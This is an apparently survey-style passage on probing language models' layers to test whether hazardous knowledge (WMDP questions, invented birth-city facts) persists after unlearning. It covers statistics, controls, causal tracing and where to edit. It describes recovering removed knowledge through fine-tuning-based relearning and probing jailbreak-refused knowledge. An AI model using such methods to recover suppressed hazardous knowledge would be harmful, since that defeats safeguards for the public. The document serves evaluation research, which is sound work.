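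Li and colleagues do not report the token, scaling or penalty they used for their near-chance probes on RMU models. A numerical failure could therefore have contributed to their result, though they report no sign of one. Training accuracy can reveal such a failure. With more coordinates than examples, a lightly penalised probe should fit its training labels almost perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless. If it does not, the optimiser has probably failed, and the test score is weak evidence about the model.

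Standardising doesn't give the probe any new information. As *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out, it only shifts and rescales the coordinates, so a linear probe can still separate any classes it could separate before. But standardising makes layers easier to compare. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) measures how much random noise a probe tolerates before it fails. At one point in a model's training, probes on late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as probes on early layers. When the noise was scaled to the typical size of each layer's activations, the ratio stayed near 2, so most of the apparent robustness of late layers came from their larger activations.

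### Sampling error

Splitting the 1,273 WMDP biology questions in half gives 636 for training and 637 for testing. If a probe guesses among four options, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{637}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.4 points, either way. A score of 28% at a single layer is therefore consistent with pure guessing.

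| Test set | Chance accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval around chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the WMDP cybersecurity questions (994) | 25% | 1.4 points | 22.3% to 27.7% |
| Half of the WMDP biology questions (637) | 25% | 1.7 points | 21.6% to 28.4% |
| A fifth of the WMDP biology questions (255) | 25% | 2.7 points | 19.7% to 30.3% |
| The 48 people in Kaleem's forget set | 8.3% | 4.0 points | 0.5% to 16.2% |

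The last row counts people because the prompts about one person are not independent. If the model has lost Velda Orrin's birth city, the probe will probably get all six of Orrin's prompts wrong together. Counting all 288 prompts as separate evidence would make the standard error look like 1.6 points.

These intervals cover only the random variation from which questions landed in the test half. The choice of training questions adds more. Zephyr-7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a four-way probe must learn 16,384 weights from 636 questions. With so few questions, perfect training accuracy is meaningless, and a different random half could give a noticeably different probe. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues average their results over five random splits. A probe trained on so few questions can also easily miss a weak signal, so some knowledge may remain when the score is near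 chance, even if the probe was fitted well.

### Picking the best layer

Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and researchers usually train a probe at each. Suppose none of the layers contains anything useful and every probe is guessing. The expected maximum of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would on average score

$$25 + 2.07 \times 1.72 \approx 28.6\%$$

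The chance that at least one layer exceeds the upper limit of 28.4% is $1 - 0.975^{32}$, or about 56%. More than half the time, a researcher who reports the best layer with an ordinary 95% interval would therefore conclude that knowledge survives in a model that has none.

Probes on different layers tend to make similar errors, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and all the probes are tested on the same questions. The 28.6% figure assumes independent layers, so it is an upper estimate for the average. A whole curve can also lie slightly above 25% because the test questions happen to favour the probes. Li and colleagues avoided selecting a layer by reporting all of them, but a reader who picks out the highest point reintroduces the selection bias.

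A separate validation set removes it. Let $a_\ell$ be the true accuracy of the probe at layer $\ell$. Its validation score is $v_\ell = a_\ell + e_\ell$ and its test score is $t_\ell = a_\ell + e'_\ell$, where the errors $e_\ell$ and $e'_\ell$ average zero and come from different questions. The researcher picks the layer $\ell^*$ with the highest validation score. This choice favours layers with a lucky $e_\ell$, but it has no connection to $e'_\ell$, so

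$$\mathbb{E}[t_{\ell^*}] = \mathbb{E}[a_{\ell^*}]$$

Gao and colleagues use about 64% of the data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. For WMDP biology, that gives about 204 validation questions. If all 32 probes were guessing independently, the highest validation score would average about 31%, but that probe's test score would average 25%.

Choosing the layer on separate questions leaves a smaller test set, which raises the standard error from 1.7 to 2.7 points. Nested cross-validation recovers most of the lost precision by testing on each part of the questions in turn and choosing the layer again using only the remaining parts. The token and penalty need to be chosen the same way, because trying five tokens at 32 layers gives 160 combinations, and the best one may score well partly by chance.

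### Controls

A held-out score above chance shows that the hidden states contain something predictive, which may or may not be the model's knowledge. The simplest control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical facts, does this ten times and averages the results. For birth cities, the shuffle should swap cities between people, so that all of Orrin's prompts get the same wrong city. If the probe still beats chance on the test part, information has probably leaked between the training and test parts.

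The Rome study also adapts the control to regression, reporting

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real labels}}{\text{error on the shuffled labels}}$$

If a probe's predicted birth years are off by 10 years on average, and by 40 after shuffling, the result is 0.75. This is easier to interpret than the 10-year error alone, which could be good or bad depending on how spread out the birth years are.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself, using part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its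 accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did.

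Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate on real tags than probes on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can memorise more easily at the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

For Kaleem's birth cities, a control task would assign each person a random city. If the data were split by person, the probe could only guess on the test set, because memorising one person's random city wouldn't help it predict another's. The split already prevents the memorisation that this control task would detect.

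Control tasks remain useful when examples on both sides of the split share some other feature. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover an answer when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes still beat this control by an average AUC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. With real people, researchers could similarly shuffle birth cities among people whose names have the same linguistic origin. Any advantage the probe had over that control would reflect more than the linguistic origin of the names.

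Selectivity can be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses a prompt to get a language model to perform the probing task. The method scored 74.5% on a random-tag task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared. Another test in the same study pointed to the opposite conclusion. The study questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since representations can also make random labels easier to learn.

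The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends selectivity and takes a high value to mean that the representation encodes the property. Even if it does, the property may be obvious from the text. A topic probe would do well on real labels and poorly on random ones, so it would be highly selective even if the model had learned only the vocabulary of virology.

Researchers address this with a text-only baseline, a second classifier trained on the same labels and split but given only the words of the prompt or the model's initial token embeddings. If this baseline reaches 30% on multiple-choice questions, a probe score of 30% is no evidence that the model has the knowledge. The cues that Feng and colleagues found in TOFU-style questions could produce such a result.

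Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show how much difference a baseline of this kind can make in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They compared the hidden states of BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. English part-of-speech tags carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The fixed vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, so the context captured by BERT contributed only 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than the fixed vectors.

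Researchers can also run the same probe on a different model. A copy of the architecture with random weights shows how well the probe does when the hidden states are only a random transformation of the input. An unrelated trained model shows how much of the accuracy general language ability could explain. The closest comparison is a model trained the same way but without the forget set.

### Information and ease of extraction

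Pimentel and colleagues object to the usual preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a label $T$ and a hidden state $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once $R$ is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is, and have no reason to penalise memorisation.

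Under the same definition, a model's hidden states cannot contain more information about the label than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. If different texts produce different hidden states, the computation loses no information either. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence.

Mutual information is useless for testing whether a model has unlearned birth cities. Each name belongs to one person with one birth city, so the name determines the city. A large enough lookup table could map "Velda Orrin" to "Lisbon" without a model. With twelve equally common cities, hidden states that identify the name contain all $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits about the city, whether the model learned the cities, unlearned them or never saw them.

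Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that can distinguish these models. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. The usable information from $X$ about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach using $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, it measures what a linear probe can use. For linear regression with suitable assumptions, it is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the labels.

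Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains full information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes much more of the information usable. The layers of a network can do something similar. The name "Velda Orrin" is in the input, and a model that has learned the fact turns the name into a representation of Lisbon that a linear probe can use.

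If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 1.2 bits on people left out of its training data, compared with 3.6 bits for guessing, the hidden states provide at least about 2.4 bits of linearly usable information about the city. For a model that never learned the cities, this difference should be about zero.

Even a linear probe can memorize its training examples, so the split by person is still needed. GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 coordinates, far more than the 108 people whose cities the model learned, so a linear probe could memorize all their cities. Memorization would not help it with people it has not seen. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become reliable as the number of examples grows, but more slowly for richer sets of predictors.

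Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that the field pursue ease of extraction instead of probe size or total information, and mention Xu and colleagues' work as a possible way to define it. Ease of extraction also matters more for unlearning. The attention and MLP parts of each layer begin by multiplying a normalised hidden state by a weight matrix, so linearly readable information is readily available to the rest of the model. It is also available to anyone with the weights and a few labelled examples.

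But an attacker can also use nonlinear methods. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information in nonlinear form and very little that is linearly usable. Training a stronger probe does not guarantee a correct estimate either. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. In several languages they still recovered less information from BERT than from the fixed word vectors, although in theory BERT's hidden states contain at least as much.

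## Finding the layers where hazardous knowledge can be read

Researchers can train the same probe at every layer of a model and plot its accuracy against the layer number, which gives the *layer curve*. They should do this first for the original model, because an unlearned model's curve means little without the original's for comparison.

The label, the token and the split of facts into training and test sets should stay the same at every layer, while the penalty should be chosen separately for each. The embedding is also a point on the curve, so *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains 29 probes on a model with 28 layers.

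### Reading the curve

The embeddings of "Velda Orrin was born in the city of" contain the question but not the answer, which the model has to compute using its weights. When a layer looks up the city, it adds something to the residual stream that a probe can read as Lisbon. The probe's accuracy rises at that layer and tends to stay high in later ones because the stream carries the addition forward.

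Suppose the curve for GPT-2 Small at the last token, "of", looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | 0 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 8% | 15% | 30% | 75% | 88% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 84% |

Layer 0 provides a check on the probe. The embedding there depends only on the word "of" and its position, so it is identical for all prompts of the same length. A probe that beats chance at layer 0 must be using something like prompt length.

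The first layer above chance seems to be layer 5. With 108 people and twelve cities, the 95% interval around chance ends at about 13.5%, but this limit applies to a single layer and the curve has thirteen points, so one of them could exceed it by chance. A better threshold comes from shuffling the cities between people a few hundred times, redrawing the whole curve each time, and taking the value that only 5% of the curves' highest points exceed. Even if the real curve first exceeds this threshold at a later layer, that does not prove that the earlier layers lack the city.

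The steepest rise, from layer 6 to layer 7, suggests that layer 7 adds much of the information that makes the city readable at "of". Layer 7 may have retrieved the city itself, or copied it from another token where an earlier layer had already put it.

The layer with the highest accuracy could easily change with another sample, because the results for layers 8 to 11 differ by only a few people. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, point out that high accuracy at a layer may only reflect information that the model encoded many layers earlier. They therefore look for the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply, and require its accuracy to be close to the peak. But a probe score also grows when the hidden state vectors get longer, so a steep rise need not mean that the concept has become easier to read.

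If the model answers every prompt correctly, the birth city can still be read linearly from the last hidden state, after normalisation, because the model's own output layer does so. The probe's accuracy must therefore fall in the late layers because it had too little training data to find that readout. For other labels, such as whether a text is harmful, the model may not keep the information until the end if its output doesn't depend on it, so a late fall could reflect a real loss.

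Researchers can partly separate what a layer adds from what it inherits by training the probe on the change in the hidden state,

$$\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

as *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does for abstract rules. If a probe on the full hidden state succeeds at layer 10 and a probe on the change fails, layer 10 is probably just passing the city along. Success is harder to interpret, since a layer can also amplify something that was already there.

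### Where models look facts up

A layer curve cannot locate the weights that hold a fact, so researchers intervene on the model instead. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed *causal tracing*, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle" damages the prediction. The third run repeats the noisy one but restores a single hidden state from the first. The effect of that hidden state is

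$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

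Researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once (ten in one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023)), so a peak locates the knowledge only approximately, to a band of layers. The next section discusses whether that band is also the right place to edit.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the fact gets from the name to the end of the prompt. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model, on about 1,200 facts each, and found three steps:

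1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, such as "was born in", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick the right attribute from the subject's hidden state and copy it to the last token.

For the first step, they read intermediate hidden states with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to them without any training. They then measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which approached 50% in the upper layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

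To study the later steps, they blocked the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention update at the last token gave the eventual answer the highest score, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates.

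If GPT-2 Small handles Velda Orrin the same way, the city first becomes readable at "Orrin". That token cannot attend to "was born in", so its hidden state has to contain the city as well as whatever else the model has learned about her. Attention copies Lisbon to "of" only later. The steep rise at layer 7 in the invented curve would then reflect this copying, and the lookup would have happened earlier, at "Orrin". *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) accordingly uses two probes, one at the entity's name to test whether the model has retrieved a fact and one at the final token to test whether it has computed the answer.

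In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) applied probes to the neutral sentence "This document describes [entity]" and could often predict what a model would say about the entity once jailbroken. This provides some support for the idea that an entity's attributes are available in the model before anyone asks for them.

The logit lens can miss such attributes. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank at the subject token beforehand was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. It would not have appeared among the top ten tokens, though a trained probe might still have detected it.

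Later work confirms part of this account. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model had got right. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention had the larger effect, so Choe and colleagues concluded that those models store facts there.

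This conclusion may be too strong. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already found a strong effect of early attention in GPT-J, and attributed it to the model assembling the subject's name from several tokens. When that study froze the attention modules in their noisy state, it found that attention was not an important route for recalling the fact. Choe and colleagues likewise found that severing early attention in Qwen barely reduced the effect. They took this as a flaw in the severing method and turned to a stronger test, which removes the attention output altogether and did reduce recall. But removing it could also prevent Qwen from recognising Velda Orrin's name, and Qwen would then fail to recall her birthplace wherever it stores the fact.

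In GPT models, both MLPs and attention heads hold knowledge. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights map the subject to the answer.

### Readable, stored and used

Three claims about Velda Orrin's birth city are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

- The city is *readable* at a layer if a probe can predict it from the hidden states there, for people the probe has not seen.
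- It is *stored* in the weights that let the model get from the name to the city. Evidence for this comes from changing those weights or disabling the parts that contain them.
- It is *used* at a layer if changing how the hidden state represents the city changes what the model does. Researchers could replace the hidden state at "Orrin" with that of someone born in Oslo and see whether the answer becomes Oslo.

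With the prompt "Velda Orrin's favourite colour is", a probe may read the city at "Orrin" just as well as before, although the model doesn't need the city to complete the prompt.

Palit and colleagues show that a probe can read information that does not affect the model's next token. They replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with an approximation built from many sparse features, then traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed that token on every prompt but left the average score at 101.8.

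This contrast comes partly from how the features were selected, because each group contained only features that the tracing had linked to one outcome and not the other. Many features contributed to both outcomes, and removing those lowered the score by 66 and changed 38% of the next tokens. The separation was also weaker for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones, where removing the probe-only features changed 25% of the next tokens. A birth-city probe would probably show even more overlap, because the next token is the answer itself.

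A model can also fail to use information that would help it. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, on pairs of records of an AI agent's actions. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made one of them unsafe. The guards' outputs ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, but a direction in their hidden states did so up to 94% of the time. The direction performed near chance when the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called, so it was not simply detecting the changed description.

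### Published curves for hazardous subjects

Very few curves of probe accuracy by layer exist for hazardous knowledge in unmodified models. There seems to be no published curve for an answer probe on the WMDP questions in an original language model. Li and colleagues probed every layer, but they describe doing so on models that had already undergone RMU. Without a curve from before unlearning, we can't tell at which layers, if any, those probes would have worked on the original models. A later section covers a curve that does exist for a model of genomes.

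Most of the published curves come from topic probes or similar classifiers. Jiao and Anderson's curve for unsafe tool use peaked in the intermediate layers and declined towards the last layer, which determines a guard model's output. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of harmful text that uses every layer, giving more weight to those whose probes do better on validation data. The detector was tested on four models using F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Its average F1 over seven benchmarks was between 85.6% and 86.7%, while guard models built from the same four models but using only the last layer scored between 70.7% and 83.4%. The gap suggests that earlier layers hold useful information about harm, but it does not show which ones. Part of the gap may also come from training the detector on examples from the same seven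 benchmarks.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) reports probe accuracy that was high and nearly constant across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, apart from a dip at layer 2. The probes covered 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, and their accuracy averaged about 90%. But each category had only ten harmful prompts, and vocabulary alone could probably separate these from ordinary instructions. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on harmful prompts from a different dataset, accuracy stayed high in the intermediate layers but fell in the earliest and latest ones.

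*DANGERLENS* (2026) studies hazardous knowledge more directly, but it does not measure probe accuracy. It compares pairs of models that behave alike after safety training, where only one model in each pair was previously exposed to harmful material, and measures how accessible hazardous concepts are at each layer. The difference in accessibility was near zero at the first layer in all three model sizes. It peaked near the midpoint in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.255, and nearer the output in the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

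These results make the middle layers a reasonable place to start, but they do not show where a model's answers to WMDP questions become readable.

### Why each layer needs its own probe

Two layers can have equally accurate probes that read different directions. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using the hidden state of the last token. They compared the weight vectors by their cosine similarity,

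$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs from different layers scored below 0.5, especially those involving early layers. Adjacent layers were moderately similar, and the late layers resembled each other more.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let toxic and harmless texts at some layer lie at $+a\,v$ and $-a\,v$, where $v$ is a unit vector, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A probe that reads a direction with cosine $c$ to $v$ has accuracy

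$$\Phi\left(\frac{c\,a}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $a/\sigma = 2$, the right direction gives 97.7%. A direction borrowed from another layer gives 84.1% if its cosine is 0.5, and 65.5% if it is 0.2. Deleting the borrowed direction from the hidden states works badly too. At a cosine of 0.5, it leaves a part of $v$ with 87% of the original length. A single direction therefore cannot serve to detect or remove toxicity throughout the network.

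The probe direction can change between layers even though the residual stream carries earlier signals forward, because later layers can add larger signals about toxicity in new directions. They also add unrelated variation, and a good probe gives less weight to directions where this variation is large, even if the original signal is still there. Low similarity between two probes therefore does not prove that the older signal has gone. Applying the layer 5 probe to the hidden states of layer 20 would test this directly.

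Noise in the training data also lowers the cosine. To measure this effect, Jiao and Anderson estimated the same direction twice from separate halves of their data. The similarity between the two estimates reached 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model. Atil and colleagues report no such check, so some of the difference between their layers could be estimation error. They also studied toxicity, which is largely a matter of tone. Directions that encode facts about virology may differ between layers too, but their experiment did not test this.

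### Comparing labels and models

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models, so researchers usually use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the last layer's number. The table gives the relative depth of the layers where Palit and colleagues found the steepest rise for four labels in Gemma-2-2B (last layer 25) and Llama-3.2-1B (last layer 15).

| Label | Gemma: layer (depth) | Accuracy | Llama: layer (depth) | Accuracy |
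|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or not | 22 (0.88) | 90.0% | 14 (0.93) | 90.9% |
| Positive or negative review | 21 (0.84) | 80.1% | 15 (1.00) | 63.0% |
| Multi-step or one-step question | 15 (0.60) | 87.6% | 9 (0.60) | 76.5% |
| True or false statement | 14 (0.56) | 88.2% | 1 (0.07) | 55.2% |

Within Gemma, changing the label moves the steepest rise by up to eight layers. Between the models, the steepest rise occurs at a similar relative depth for toxicity and for the type of question. The depths differ for true and false statements, but there the Llama probe is barely better than chance, and the location of the steepest rise is meaningless when the curve is almost flat. Researchers should check that each curve rises substantially before comparing these depths.

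The layer identified for toxicity also depends heavily on whether one looks for the first layer above chance or the steepest rise in the average score. Toxicity was linearly readable from the early layers in both models, but the average score rose most steeply near the end of the network.

The depth at which accuracy first gets halfway from chance to its maximum is a more stable measure than the peak. For the invented birth-city curve, halfway is about 50%, and the curve crosses it between layers 6 and 7, at a relative depth of about 0.54. Resampling the people and redrawing the curve each time gives a margin of error for this depth.

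Two models don't necessarily perform the same computation at the same relative depth. The peaks in *DANGERLENS* did not move steadily with model size, and Qwen and Llama models may retrieve facts in different ways. A curve from one model can suggest where to look in another, but researchers still have to plot the second model's curve, using the same label and at the same token.

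## Choosing which layers to edit

The layer where a probe reads an answer most accurately can be a poor place to remove it. In the invented curve for GPT-2 Small, probe accuracy at the token "of" peaks at layer 9 but is already 75% at layer 7. An edit to layer 9 alone could stop the model from answering "Lisbon", but a probe could still read the city at layers 7 and 8, which the edit leaves unchanged.

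To remove an answer from the whole network, researchers therefore have to start editing no later than the first layer where a probe can read the answer at any token. If the model looks up the city at "Orrin" and then copies it to "of", the curve at "Orrin" determines the latest layer where editing can start.

The layer curve doesn't show how much earlier to start editing. Early layers also compute features that the model uses for almost every prompt, so editing them can damage unrelated abilities. The curve also doesn't show which layers the model relies on for its answer. Researchers can compare layers in three other ways, all of which intervene on the model.

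### What the alternatives measure and cost

Causal tracing, described in the previous section, measures how far the right answer recovers when researchers restore one part of a run damaged by noise. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restores one MLP's output at a single token each time, then averages the recovery over prompts and tokens to get one score per layer. A high score means the model can use what this MLP writes to reach the answer. A probe can't show this, because it may read information that the model doesn't use.

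Tracing needs no training, but it requires many runs of the model. Tracing 1,000 ten-token prompts across 32 layers takes 320,000 restored runs, whereas a probe can use the hidden states at every layer from a single run per prompt. On Zephyr-7B, tracing took Fang and colleagues about 2 hours and 10 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the unlearning update itself. They therefore trace each model once, on general facts, and reuse the scores for every forget set. They support this reuse by showing that layer profiles were similar for general facts, questions about Harry Potter and questions about BBC news, but they did not include hazardous subjects in the comparison.

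A second method steers the model at one layer at a time and measures how far its benchmark score falls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a hidden state from a few out of thousands of learned directions, called features. The researchers find features that respond strongly to the forget set. While the model answers questions, they add a multiple of a feature's direction $d_j$ to the hidden state,

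$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_j$$

with $\alpha$ negative to suppress the feature. The weights stay the same. The score shows how much the model's answers depend on the steered directions, including any dependence that has nothing to do with the hazardous subject.

Steering requires a trained autoencoder for every layer. Training them takes a lot of compute unless someone has already published a set, as Google has for its Gemma 2 models. The rest of the compute goes to benchmark runs. Testing three feature counts at each of six layers takes 18 runs through the questions.

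The third method, plain search, unlearns at each candidate set of layers and compares the resulting models. It is the only one of the three that measures the outcome researchers care about. A 32-layer model has 29 windows of four adjacent layers, so at 6 minutes each, updating them all would take just under 3 hours, not much longer than the tracing. This estimate excludes the evaluations, and each window may need its own settings. The search must also be repeated for each new forget set, while tracing scores can be reused if the layer profile really is stable.

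### What happened when researchers compared layers

Li and colleagues chose RMU's layers by search. They compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, because they found this sufficient and it saves memory. The forward pass can stop at the chosen layer, and the gradient passes back through only three layers. In both Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, the chosen layer is about a quarter of the way through the network. RMU works by giving later layers vectors they cannot process, so it needs enough layers after the edit for the disruption to take effect. A good layer for RMU therefore need not be one where a probe predicts the answer well, or where the model stores it.

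KUDA chooses layers with causal tracing, then changes their MLP output matrices so that hidden states on the text to be forgotten point away from their original directions. The highest tracing scores were in layers 3 to 6, but editing those layers failed to remove the knowledge and badly damaged general ability. Editing layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 also failed to remove it. The best results came from editing layers between 4 and 9, just above the peak.

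Fang and colleagues built this pattern into their selection rule. They take the ten highest-scoring layers, start from the middle of that list and search towards deeper layers for four consecutive layers, more than half of which are on the list. This gave layers 6 to 9. They designed the rule after seeing which layers worked, so its choice of a good window is weak evidence that tracing alone can find one. KUDA outperformed RMU on three models, but it also uses a different loss and filters its gradients to protect retained knowledge, so the layer choice may have contributed little.

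Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *ZeroUnlearn*. Their method rewrites MLP weights so that a prompt about a forgotten fact leads to a neutral output, such as the end of the text. They traced 1,000 prompts and found that the effect of MLPs at the last token of the subject's name peaked in the early layers, but editing those layers significantly harmed the models' general abilities. For two Llama models, they therefore chose the middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the prompt peaked.

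Editing the middle layers also had side effects. When Lin and colleagues unlearned 1,000 facts in Llama-3.2-3B with a large-batch version of the method, the average probability of the old answers fell from 22.1% to zero, but accuracy on neighbouring facts, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%.

The steering study found the largest effect at a much earlier layer. Wang and colleagues compared layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of a 26-layer Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Steering at layer 3 lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions the most, and the drop shrank with depth. They did not report how steering at each layer affected other abilities, which matters because a model that has stopped working also fails the WMDP questions.

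Their later results suggest that general damage to the model explains much of the drop. After choosing layer 3, they suppressed a single feature related to cyber threats. At the stronger of two settings, WMDP accuracy fell from 37.6% to 27.1%, but MMLU also fell from 56.8% to 25.1%, about chance, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 43.8% to zero. RMU, applied to layers 1 to 3 of the same model, reached the same 27.1% on WMDP and kept MMLU at 56.0%. Early layers were therefore a reasonable place to apply RMU but a very poor place to suppress this feature, a difference that cannot be seen from WMDP accuracy alone.

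One study of resistance to relearning instead suggests editing later layers. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) train a probe to separate forget text from harmless text at one layer. They then freeze the probe and train the model until the probe classifies forget text as harmless, alongside an NPO-style loss on the output. They tried the probe at twelve layers of a 32-layer model, using the Harry Potter books from the MUSE benchmark as the forget set.

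Before any relearning, the choice of layer made almost no difference to forgetting. The models reproduced none of the text and answered none of the questions about it. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for 100 steps on a sample of the forget set and measured how much knowledge came back. They scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one, a measure on which the original model had scored 45.9.

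| Layer of the probe | Answers after relearning | Verbatim text after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 38.2 | 8.0 |
| 18 | 33.5 | 7.1 |
| 21 | 39.2 | 20.1 |
| 23 | 31.9 | 6.7 |
| 28 | 38.0 | 12.2 |
| 32 | 33.0 | 6.8 |

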